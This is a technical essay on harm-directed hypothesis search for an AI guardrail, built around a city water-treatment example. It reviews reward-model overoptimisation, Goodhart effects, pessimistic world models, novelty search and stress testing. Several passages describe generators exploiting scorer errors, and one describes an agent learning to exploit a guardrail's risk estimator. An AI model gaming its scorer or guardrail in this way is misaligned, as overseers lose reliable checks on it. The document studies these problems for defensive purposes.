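A search can also return dangers that aren't real. The risk is greatest when engineers train the generator to maximise the harm score rather than to sample from a harm-weighted target. At β = 1, a correct sampler writes h5, the far-fetched poisoning story, in less than 1% of its draws, because the posterior counts as much as the harm. A generator that maximises harm alone should write only h5, because it has the highest harm score in the city's table.

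The harm scorer is right about h5, since the inhibitor would certainly poison people if h5 were true. But h5 is implausible given what the city knows. Suppose h5 is that someone at the factory adds a slow poison to the inhibitor. It takes about ten more bits to write down than h1, so its prior odds against h1 are about 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that residents in the pilot district gave blood samples, and that the normal results were nine times as probable under h1 as under h5. The odds are then 1 to 9,000, as in the table. A generator that maximises harm ignores both the prior odds and the blood results. With more freedom, it could propose something even less plausible, such as that the inhibitor is pure cyanide, even though everyone in the pilot is still alive.

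A hypothesis can also score high only because the scorer is wrong. Under h2, the inhibitor breaks down into something harmless, such as a phosphate. Suppose the scorer misclassifies it as an organophosphate pesticide and puts the harm probability at 0.6 instead of 0.01. Comparing h2 with the data doesn't expose the error, because h2 fits the evidence. The product of its posterior and harm probability rises from 0.078% to 4.7%, and even a perfect sampler at β = 1 then draws h2 about three-quarters of the time. If a summer trial on old pipes later ruled out h3 and h4, the average harm probability should drop to 0.18%, but the guardrail would compute 4.9% and refuse. Weighting by the posterior doesn't protect the city against this kind of mistake, although it does protect against h5.

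### How selection turns noise into apparent danger

The scorer's mistakes don't have to be large for the generator to exploit them. Suppose a search scores 1,000 hypotheses and the true harm probability is 1.8% under every one of them. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), so each hypothesis has true log-odds of −4. The scorer's log-odds are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Most of the scores lie between 0.7% and 4.7%.

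The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve is 3.24 on average. The highest score should therefore be near −4 + 3.24 = −0.76 in log-odds, or about 32%, even though all the hypotheses are equally dangerous. The error grows as the search covers more hypotheses.

| Hypotheses scored | Highest log-odds, on average | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 10 | −2.46 | 7.9% |
| 100 | −1.49 | 18% |
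| 1,000 | −0.76 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.86 | 70% |

Other ways of using the same 1,000 scores are much less affected. The scores average about 2.8%. A sampler that picks hypotheses in proportion to their scores, as it would at β = 1 with equal posteriors, picks ones with an average score of 6.4%. The bound based on the plausible set is affected more because it is the highest score in the set.

When hypotheses do differ in harm, selection finds some real danger along with the noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for separating the two when both follow bell curves and the errors average zero:

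expected true value = mean + (score − mean) × Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(error))

Suppose the true log-odds also vary around −4 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 scores is then about 64%. Half of its distance from the mean is noise, so the expected true log-odds are −1.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 15%. The search has found something far more dangerous than a typical hypothesis, but the city shouldn't believe the 64%. The formula requires both variances, which the city can estimate only by having someone independently check a sample of hypotheses.

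Selecting for high scores also hides the opposite mistake, where the scorer underestimates harm. If the scorer wrongly gives h4 a harm probability of 0.001, the search is unlikely to return h4, and checking the hypotheses it does return won't reveal the error.

### Penalised maximisation is weighted sampling

Engineers who train a generator to maximise a score usually add a penalty for moving away from a starting distribution. Let s(h) be the score, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the starting distribution is the posterior P, the generator q should maximise

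Σ q(h) × s(h) − (1/λ) × D(q, P)

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. To solve this, define the exponentially weighted distribution

q*(h) = P(h | D) × exp(λ × s(h)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives λ × s(h) = log Z + log q*(h) − log P(h | D). Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in P and leaves

(1/λ) × [log Z − D(q, q*)]

Only the divergence depends on q. It is never negative and equals zero when q is q*, so the best generator samples from q*, the exponentially weighted distribution. If the score s(h) is log harm(h), then exp(λ × s(h)) is harm(h)^λ, and q* is the harm-weighted target with β = λ.

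In the city example, always writing h5 would be best without the penalty, because h5 has the highest possible score, 0. At λ = 1, a generator that did this would have a penalty of 9.21, for a total of −9.21, while one that always wrote h3 would total −4.42. The harm-weighted target has the highest possible total, −4.15, which is the logarithm of the average harm probability.

So a maximiser with the right penalty is safe from h5, at least if it starts from the exact posterior. If it starts from an existing network, it misses the modes that network missed, as relative trajectory balance does.

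The penalty does not correct the scorer's errors. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, points out that when two outputs start with equal probability, training favours one over the other based only on the difference in their scores. If the scorer ranks the worse output higher, training makes that output more common.

How much harm this does depends on λ. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator with three possible outputs. Two are common, one with a quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, the other with a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of only 0.4, but an irrelevant feature raises its score to 0.64. Under the formula for q*, the average quality starts at 0.74, rises to 0.85 at λ = 50, and falls to 0.40 at λ = 500, where the generator produces almost nothing but the bad output.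 Moderate optimisation helps because the scorer is mostly right, but strong optimisation favours the rare output that the scorer overrates.

### What experiments on over-optimisation found

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models in 2022. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and tracked how the gold score changed.

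The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to climb. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score was close to

d × (a − b × d) for the best of n answers, and d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy. For the best of n, the gain peaks at d = a / 2b and is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage. A divergence penalty acted like stopping the training early: it did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although the researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

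Independent noise like that in the selection example can't explain the fall, because with such noise the expected true value always rises with the score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for conditions under which optimisation achieves nothing. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as true value plus error and ask how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

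If the score is heavy-tailed, a generator can provably reach any average score while staying as close as one likes to its starting distribution. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average, with a divergence from the starting distribution of only 0.15. The generator can get the same gain by raising the chance of a score above a million to just one in 100,000, with a divergence of 0.0003. If scores followed a standard bell curve, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% would require a divergence of about 5,000. If the extreme scores come from scorer error, none of this gain reflects greater harm.

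The same thing happens, under slightly stronger conditions, when selection keeps every item that scores above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually leaves the selected items with a true value no better than average. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, a high enough threshold makes the true value of the selected items as high as one likes.

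The error must be independent of the true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true values follow a standard bell curve, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for true values between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. The error averages zero at every true value, but the highest scores all come from true values between −1 and 1. Similarly, if a harm scorer were accurate about familiar dangers but erratic about harmless chemistry, the hypotheses it scored as most harmful would mostly be harmless.

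Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. They suspect that the fall Gao and colleagues saw came from errors that depend on the true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train no separate reward model, so removing the separate scorer does not solve the problem.

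For a harm search, the theorem about tails matters mainly when the score measures severity. The number of people a disaster might kill has no natural limit and may well be heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a different divergence penalty, which limits the influence of extreme scores and prevents unbounded inflation for a broad class of tails. A harm probability can't be heavy-tailed because it can't exceed 1, but the scorer can still greatly overrate a hypothesis. If the true probability of harm is one in a million and the scorer assigns 0.5, the hypothesis gets 500,000 times its proper weight at β = 1.

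Recent work has moved towards asking how much optimisation a given amount of checking can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as choosing among bell-curve variables using noisy comparisons, which is close to the selection example. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the permitted divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score.

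Squaring the number of comparisons therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Keeping the best of n candidates produces a divergence of about log n − 1. If the model applies to harm scorers, then with a scorer trained on 10,000 comparisons, choosing the most alarming of a billion hypotheses would be little better than choosing the most alarming of some tens of thousands, because the extra search would mostly select for the scorer's errors.

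The choice of which hypotheses to check also matters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge that is right about typical outputs but overrates a few rare bad ones. Suppose there are 1,000 bad outputs, which together account for one in 1,000 draws, and each expert label corrects the judge only on the output it concerns. The paper's theorem implies that, with 95% probability, 1.8 million labels on typical draws would still leave at least a dozen bad outputs uncorrected, and strong optimisation would concentrate on those.

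Their alternative, envelope sampling, takes outputs from a model already optimised against the faulty judge and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. About 20,000 labels are then enough to correct every bad output with the same probability. In experiments on clinical notes and on a test of flattery, correcting the judge this way reduced exploitation of its errors, while correcting it on ordinary samples did not. The method assumes the truth lies within a known distance of the judge's scores, which the researchers concede usually can't be verified. The practical advice for the city is to have chemists check the hypotheses that a harm-directed search returns, because checking typical ones would reveal little about the errors such a search will find.

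*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a similar but broader result. It gives conditions under which almost any objective based on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the optimiser is capable enough, while limiting the optimiser's capability by the right amount produces good outcomes.

### World models trained to be pessimistic

In offline reinforcement learning, researchers already train a model of the world to predict bad outcomes while keeping it consistent with data. Offline methods learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed set of records without new trials. One approach learns a world model from the records and then trains the policy inside it. The policy tends to exploit the model's errors by choosing actions that the model wrongly predicts will succeed, much as a generator can exploit a scorer that overestimates harm.

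Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, respond by making the model an opponent. Let V(π, T) be the total reward that policy π expects in world model T. They look for

the policy π that maximises [the minimum of V(π, T) over all models T that fit the data]

A model fits the data if its predictions on the recorded situations stay close to those of the model with the highest likelihood. It can still predict the worst outcomes in other situations, because this condition doesn't apply there. If the true dynamics are in the set of models that fit the data, the lowest value under any model in the set can't exceed the true value. The argument for the plausible set of hypotheses has the same form.

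Nobody can search the whole set directly, so the algorithm, RAMBO, alternates between two players. It begins by fitting the world model to the data in the ordinary way. It then simulates a few steps from recorded situations, updates the policy to raise its expected reward, and updates the world model to reduce

λ × V(π, T) − average log-likelihood of the recorded data under T

The first term rewards the model for predicting outcomes that are bad for the current policy, and the second keeps its predictions consistent with the data. The two updates then repeat. Rigter and colleagues set λ, the weight on the first term, to 0.0003, or to zero for datasets where pessimism didn't help.

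RAMBO was tested on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets. The table gives total scores on twelve datasets of simulated robots running and six of a robot finding its way through a maze.

| Method | Running | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO, settings chosen by testing in the real environment | 826 | 67 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen from the records alone | 786 | 38 |
| The same without adversarial updates | 694 | 46 |
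| MOReL (earlier method with a world model) | 773 | 0 |
| COMBO (earlier method with a world model) | 770 | 138 |
| CQL (no world model) | 767 | 304 |

The adversarial updates clearly helped on the running tasks. The top figure is partly due to selection, because it uses the best of three settings for each dataset. Choosing the settings without real tests removes most of the lead over earlier methods. Every method with a world model did badly on the mazes.

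*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) later found that λ is hard to set. On one of the running datasets, varying λ between 0 and 0.005 made no clear difference to the estimated values. At 0.05 the estimates fell towards extreme negative numbers, and at 0.1 the training collapsed. The paper's replacement method instead sets an explicit radius and trains the world model to predict outcomes about as bad as the worst within that distance of the recorded one. Widening the radius makes the model more cautious in a controlled way, and the new method significantly outperformed RAMBO.

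*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) also reports that RAMBO learns unstably, and presents a method that performs better on twelve tasks. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still trains the policy and world model against each other, but has the world model adapt to each change in the policy. It reports better results than earlier methods on twelve noisy robot tasks and three that simulate control of a fusion reactor.

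### What carries over to hypotheses

The basic design carries over well: one term can push a hypothesis generator to look for harm while a second keeps it consistent with the evidence. The robot results suggest that both terms matter. Copying RAMBO's loss exactly would be a mistake, though, because it uses the average log-likelihood per record, while a posterior uses the total. Suppose the city ran its pilot ten times and each set of blood tests favoured h1 over h5 by nine to one. The total evidence against h5 would be 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to one. The average would still be nine to one, so ten trials would restrain the generator no more than one trial would.

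The likelihood also can't constrain the generator where there are no data. A winter trial, for example, doesn't limit what a hypothesis can predict about August. RAMBO's world model can predict the worst outcomes in situations its data don't cover, which may be reasonable for a robot that can avoid those situations. The city can't test every season before it approves anything, so it needs a prior to distinguish h4 from less plausible claims about summer.

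The city's action is also fixed while the search runs, so the search doesn't need the alternating updates. But an agent trained against the guardrail may learn to exploit errors in the risk estimator, a problem that Bengio and colleagues leave open.

The benchmark scores measure how well the robots performed, not whether the dangers described by the pessimistic models were real. A model that described false dangers could still help a policy by discouraging it from entering unfamiliar situations. So although the experiments are fair evidence for combining pessimism with data, they are only weak evidence that the combination finds true hypotheses.

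### Checking what the search returns

The city should start by recomputing the prior and likelihood of each hypothesis the search returns, using a program that played no part in training the generator. For h5 this gives odds of 1 to 9,000 against h1, and the product of posterior and harm is 0.01%. The check takes little compute and catches any hypothesis that plainly contradicts the data. It misses the misrated h2, which still fits the data equally well. It can also fail if the likelihood is itself an estimate, such as a language model's judgement of how well a story explains the trial. If such estimates have a typical error of 1 in the natural logarithm, the largest overestimate among 1,000 would be by a factor of about 26, which would make odds of 1 to 9,000 look like 1 to 350.

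To correct for scorer errors, the city should get a second harm score from a different model or a toxicologist who hasn't seen the first score. In the selection example, an independent scorer with the same amount of noise would, on average, give the winning hypothesis its correct log-odds of −4, or about 1.8%. If the city has no good estimate of the variances, it should use the second score alone, because averaging the two would keep half of the selected error and give about 8.5%.

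Two scorers that learned from the same texts will share some mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second score is still about 20% on average. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper, which Aouad and colleagues review, that groups of reward models reduce this kind of exploitation but don't eliminate it. Rescoring also doesn't help with h5, whose harm score is right. And if the second scorer underrates a real danger, rescoring can clear it by mistake.

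A generator that has to fit the data may learn to rescue bad hypotheses with extra assumptions. It could add to h5 that blood tests can't detect the poison. The normal results would then no longer count against h5, which improves its odds ninefold. But if the new detail takes 12 bits to write down, it lowers the prior by a factor of about 4,000, and the odds fall to roughly 1 to 4 million. An assumption that explains away these test results raises the odds only if it takes three bits or fewer. The city should therefore penalize every added assumption, but only once, since a prior based on length already includes the penalty.

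The penalty for a hypothesis's assumptions depends on the language used to describe it. "Sabotage" is a single word, but it assumes a culprit, a motive and a way into the factory. Penalizing assumptions can also make real accidents look very improbable, because many of them need several things to go wrong together. If the full account of h4 needed twenty more bits than h1, its prior would be about a millionth of h1's, even if the compound really does turn toxic in August.

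Held-out data help when nobody trusts the prior enough to assign a probability to every detail. The city could give the generator half of the blood tests and hold back the rest. Suppose the highest readings in the first half, all within the normal range, came from one street by chance. The generator might propose that a poison collects in that street's pipes. This hypothesis would fit the first half better than h1 does, but it should lose that advantage on the held-out half.

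Testing many hypotheses on the same held-out data reintroduces selection bias, because a wrong hypothesis can fit that data well by chance. The chance that a particular wrong hypothesis outperforms the correct one by at least k to 1 on fresh data is at most 1/k. With 1,000 wrong hypotheses, the city would have to require odds of 20,000 to 1 to guarantee at most a 5% chance that any of them passes. Held-out data also can't distinguish between h1, h3 and h4, because the full trial data couldn't.

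The plausibility limit is the last check to apply, but the city has to choose it before the search begins. Suppose it considers only hypotheses with a posterior of at least 0.1%. This keeps h3 and h4 and excludes h5. Someone who had already seen the results could raise the limit to 3% to get the inhibitor approved, or lower it to 0.005% to get it blocked, and could probably find a respectable reason for either. A fixed limit also keeps a search that maximises harm from returning h5.

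A limit of 1% would also have excluded h4, even if the danger was real. A search that maximises harm subject to a plausibility limit will often return hypotheses that barely pass, because the most extreme harms tend to be the least plausible. Errors in the posterior matter most for these hypotheses. If the city overestimated the posterior of h5 tenfold, h5 would reach the 0.1% limit and the search would return it first.

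## Whether targeted search finds more than broad exploration

Targeted search favours hypotheses that predict harm, so it can find a very rare one if the harm scorer rates it as dangerous. Broad exploration generates varied plausible hypotheses regardless of what they predict, so it can find a catastrophe that the scorer rates as harmless. Bengio calls for both a sampler conditioned on harm and a more exploratory generator to look for missing modes. Anyone using both on a fixed budget would have to decide how to divide it.

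### Two hypotheses that are easy to miss

Suppose we add two hypotheses to the city's table and shrink the other posteriors slightly to make room. Under hypothesis A, the inhibitor reacts with a rarely used pipe sealant and forms a nerve poison. Its posterior is 0.00001 and its harm probability is 0.95, which the scorer estimates correctly. Under hypothesis B, the inhibitor feeds bacteria in the pipes, and the bacteria release a toxin. Its posterior is 0.005 and its true harm probability is 0.9. But the scorer learned from records of toxic chemicals, not bacteria, and estimates B's harm probability at only 0.0005.

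The table shows the chance that 1,000 draws include each hypothesis at least once.

| How the city spends 1,000 draws | Finds A | Finds B |
|---|---|---|
| All from the posterior | 1% | 99% |
| All harm-weighted, β = 1 | 45% | 15% |
| Half from each | 26% | 92% |
| All harm-weighted, β = 0.5 | 17% | 87% |

Compared with the posterior sampler, the harm-weighted sampler at β = 1 multiplies how often a hypothesis comes up by the hypothesis's harm score divided by the average harm probability. A therefore comes up about 61 times as often, and B about 1/31 as often. Splitting the draws between the two samplers gives a good chance of finding B and keeps more than half of the chance of finding A. It also gives a better chance of finding each hypothesis than a single sampler at β = 0.5. These figures assume perfect samplers, with no missed modes.

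Finding B is more valuable than finding A, because B adds about 0.45 percentage points to the average harm probability and A adds only about 0.001. A city with a 1% threshold would lose almost nothing by missing A. But A matters to a city that tolerates only a one-in-a-million risk, because A's contribution of 9.5 in a million is enough for a refusal. In that case targeted search has a much larger advantage. If all the other hypotheses together contributed a risk of only one in a million, A would make up 90% of harm-weighted draws, while 1,000 posterior draws would still find it only 1% of the time.

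### Finding a danger without recognising it

Finding B does not reveal the harm that would follow if it were true. A thousand posterior draws contain about five copies of B, each with a score half that of the reassuring h1. The city's estimate therefore stays near 1.57%, although the correct figure is now about 2.0%. If chemists read 50 of the draws, chosen at random, they have a 22% chance of reading B, and one of them would also need to know something about bacteria to recognize the harm.

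Once someone corrects the score to 0.9, B accounts for more than a fifth of all harm-weighted draws, and targeted search finds it almost immediately. If the correction applies to bacteria in general, other hypotheses about bacteria should also become easier to find. So the main benefit of broad exploration may be that it exposes errors in the scorer.

Software testers have a similar problem. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) tested applications built from many small web services and counted a failure only when a server reported an internal error, not when it returned a wrong answer marked as a success. The paper acknowledges that there may therefore be more failure modes than the 9 and 14 it reports. Sending more requests, or more varied ones, could not reveal the uncounted failures under the same rule.

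### Searching for novelty in deceptive mazes

The best-known evidence that aiming at a goal can prevent a search from reaching it comes from experiments that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published in 2011. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the search favoured networks whose robots finished close to the goal. Another ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished somewhere new. It scored the novelty of a finishing point x by its average distance to the k nearest points in the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries:

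novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, nearby earlier point)

The mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal, so a robot often had to move away from the goal before reaching it. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 40 runs | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard, 40 runs | 3 | 39 | 4 |
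| Hard with two outer walls removed, 100 runs | 2 | 5 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, and goal-directed search needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, goal-directed search did no better than selecting networks at random.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) used still harder mazes to compare novelty search with surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on the search's recent history. In a very hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 85 of 100 runs and surprise search in 99. In the hardest maze, novelty search succeeded in 48 runs and surprise search in 67, while goal-directed and random search never succeeded.

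A hypothesis that looks harmless until its last clause misleads a search in the same way as the mazes, and rewarding novelty may keep the search from dropping it early. But in the robot experiments the software could always detect when a robot had reached the goal, whereas B has no reliable test for success. The maze results are therefore good evidence about searches where the scores of partial hypotheses are misleading, but hardly any evidence about searches where the scorer fails to recognise the danger even in the complete hypothesis.

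The maze without outer walls is perhaps the closest to hypothesis search. Novelty search lost most of its advantage there because a robot could always find somewhere new by wandering further into the empty space outside. A hypothesis generator can likewise keep producing new stories by changing only a name, attributing the poisoning to a plumber named Smith and then to one named Jones. A novelty search for hypotheses therefore needs boundaries, which it can set by discarding any hypothesis whose posterior probability is too low.

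The search's success also depends on how novelty is measured. When Lehman and Stanley measured it only by how far from the goal a robot finished, 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze, compared with 39 when they used the robot's actual position. Robots in opposite corners could be the same distance from the goal and so count as alike. Similarly, if the city measured a hypothesis's novelty by its harm score, B would count as nearly identical to h1. The city should instead compare mechanisms, such as what the inhibitor reacts with and how the poison reaches people.

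A search may be able to explore broadly without ignoring its goal. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) divided the maze's single objective into many, one for the reward collected in each region, and selected robots that did well on different objectives. With 16 or 64 objectives, this outperformed MAP-Elites, a standard method that keeps the best solution found for each type of behaviour. The city could do something similar by scoring metals, organic poisons, bacteria and dosing errors separately, so that a strong hypothesis about lead doesn't crowd out the rest. This would help with dangers in the categories somebody thought to include.

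Quality-diversity search methods, such as MAP-Elites, look for good solutions that also differ from one another. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used two such methods to look for faults in trained agents and found diverse faults without needing more tests than a dedicated testing method. The equivalent for hypotheses would be to keep, for each mechanism, the one with the largest product of posterior probability and harm. Someone might then read B, which would stay on the list despite its low score because it is the best hypothesis about bacteria.

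### Stress testing aircraft

The clearest success for targeted search comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) examined a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A search algorithm chose how the simulated pilots flew, and tried to bring two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It maximised

Σ log(probability of each manoeuvre) + (a bonus for a near collision, or minus the closest distance otherwise)

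With a large enough bonus, the best result is the most probable sequence of manoeuvres that ends in a near collision. The sum of logarithms favours plausible sequences, much as the posterior favours plausible hypotheses in a search for harm. The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure.

A targeted search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found no near collisions at any time limit tested. These results are strong evidence that targeted search finds more when failures are very rare and easy to recognise.

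Some of the discoveries were less useful than one would expect from the numbers. Several near collisions required a pilot to manoeuvre against the system's instructions or accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. The sudden manoeuvres were unlikely in the simulator and would be even less likely in reality, because the simulator left out the early warnings that pilots receive. Other discoveries were important. In some three-aircraft encounters, for example, the system told every aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

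This result transfers well to hypothesis A, whose danger the scorer recognises. It doesn't transfer to B, because distance between aircraft is easy to measure, so the search had no blind spot like the scorer's for B. The study also compared targeted search with random draws from a model of ordinary flying, which correspond to posterior sampling, rather than with a search that deliberately looked for variety. Finding no near collision in an encounter did not prove that none was possible, and stress testing gives no guarantees, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field.

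### Counting types of failure

Counting failures can make a narrow search look good. Another part of the aircraft study searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and then for the reverse. It found 28 near collisions for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS, which is 39% more. But the 28 came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so by that measure TCAS had more than twice as many weaknesses.

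Recent driving tests report both numbers. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, by searching for collisions on a simulated straight road. Its method first looks for situations with many conflicts, where a conflict means that two vehicles are about to use the same space. It then tries to turn the most critical of these situations into a collision. The table compares this method with two earlier methods and two reduced versions of itself. Each method had 1,600 search steps per run, and the figures are averages.

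| Method | Collisions | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 310 | 11 |
| MOSAT (earlier method) | 266 | 9 |
| AV-Fuzzer (earlier method) | 302 | 5 |
| Without the first stage | 197 | 7 |
| Without the first stage, and with random changes | 123 | 4 |

AV-Fuzzer caused almost as many collisions as the two-stage method but found fewer than half as many types. Because it rewards closeness between vehicles, it kept returning to the same kind of near miss. Random changes did worst of all, so the results don't show that broad exploration beats targeting. The two-stage method's first stage is also targeted, but at danger that is milder and more varied than a collision.

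*DreamTest* (2026) gives a more extreme case of repetition. It trains a model to predict which situations will make an agent fail, then checks the most promising ones in a simulator. On a simulated toy car with 50 checks per run, a genetic algorithm that used these predictions found 36.8 failures on average, of which 33.0 were exact repeats of others. The remaining 3.8 covered 1.1 behavioural clusters. When the same model was used just to rank candidate situations, the search found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters. Under the genetic algorithm, less accurate models covered more clusters, because their errors pushed the search away from failures it had already found.

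The toy car was an exception, and the paper's method found the most new failures in every environment. But the toy car result is a useful warning for the city, because a good harm scorer combined with strong optimisation can return the lead hypothesis over and over.

Choosing where to start a search may need less guidance than the search itself. *Dynasto* (2026), another driving study, trained an opponent to cause crashes and separately varied the starting conditions. Varying the starts revealed about 22% more clusters of failures, but choosing them with a genetic algorithm gave no statistically detectable improvement over random sampling. About 200 distinct failures followed some 12 patterns, so the number of distinct failures can greatly overstate how much a search has covered.

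Tests of language models are closer to hypothesis search, and another language model often judges the results. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) ran more than a million tests on five systems, including chatbots and voice assistants for cars. They described each test by features such as topic, tone and spelling errors, and used an evolutionary algorithm to combine these features. The diversified versions of the algorithm also rewarded distance from archived failures and periodically replaced tests that had not caused a failure.

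All the guided searches found substantially more failures than random testing in nearly every configuration. The diversified searches found fewer failures than plain guided search but found more types of failure on all five systems. The search that best balanced the number and variety of failures replaced unsuccessful tests with the candidates furthest from the archive.

Their earlier framework, *STELLAR* (2026), did not reward diversity, yet it covered up to 98% of the failure clusters on a model that was hard to break. Random testing matched its coverage mainly on weaker models. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025), choosing diverse tests revealed more failures overall, but the benefit varied greatly between tasks.

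These studies support a targeted search that avoids repeating itself. They are only moderate evidence about searching for hypotheses, because a hypothesis has to fit the data, while a test input doesn't have to be true or even likely. Counting clusters of recognised failures also doesn't show how many failures the judge missed.

The city would be much more likely to find A if it avoided drawing the same hypotheses repeatedly. Of 1,000 harm-weighted draws, about 885 are h3 or h4. If the city removes those two from the target once it has found them, A's share of the draws rises from 0.06% to 0.53%, and the chance of finding A in 1,000 draws rises from 45% to more than 99%. This calculation again assumes a perfect sampler, and removing h3 only works if the software also removes its rewordings.

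A city that can't retrain its sampler could get some of the benefit by returning to unfinished hypotheses. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) tested AI agents in simulated conversations. Starting more conversations from the beginning brought diminishing returns, while trying different user replies from a point partway through a conversation exposed failures in more tasks. The city could likewise go back to "the inhibitor reacts with something in the network" and ask for continuations that have as little to do with lead as possible.

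### Asking people to assume failure

A premortem is a targeted search done by people. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed, and each writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in 2007. It resembles sampling hypotheses given that harm occurs, although people don't weight their explanations by a calculated posterior.

The evidence for this technique is weaker than its reputation suggests. *The premortem*, a summary of the research, reports that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. Klein later described this as a 30% improvement in identifying reasons correctly, but the original study didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra explanations people gave for a poisoning, for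 example, could all be stories like h5.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, using one of five methods. Imagining that the plan had failed, known as a premortem, reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who considered a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but these results don't show that premortems find real dangers.

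A 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff compared premortems with brainstorming. They divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel that did not know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both than the brainstorming teams. They were also better at naming the unexpected problems that had occurred in the historical project on which the exercise was based. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the thesis on this comparison, reports that the premortem was superior in three of its hypothesis tests.

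This is encouraging for targeted search because the panel checked plausibility and the real project supplied some correct answers. But the brainstorming teams were looking for risks too, and no group explored what the new fuse might do without regard to harm. The experiment also covered only one scenario, with perhaps twenty-odd teams. It supports asking the city's chemists to assume a poisoning and explain it, but it doesn't settle how much time they should spend on this.

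Engineers have more structured methods that differ in a similar way. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to combinations of causes. A failure modes and effects analysis starts with each component, lists the ways it can fail and follows the effects forwards. A hazard and operability study applies prompts such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to a design. For the city, the prompt "more nutrients" might lead analysts from the inhibitor to bacteria, even if nobody had poison in mind. They would still have to recognise why bacteria mattered.

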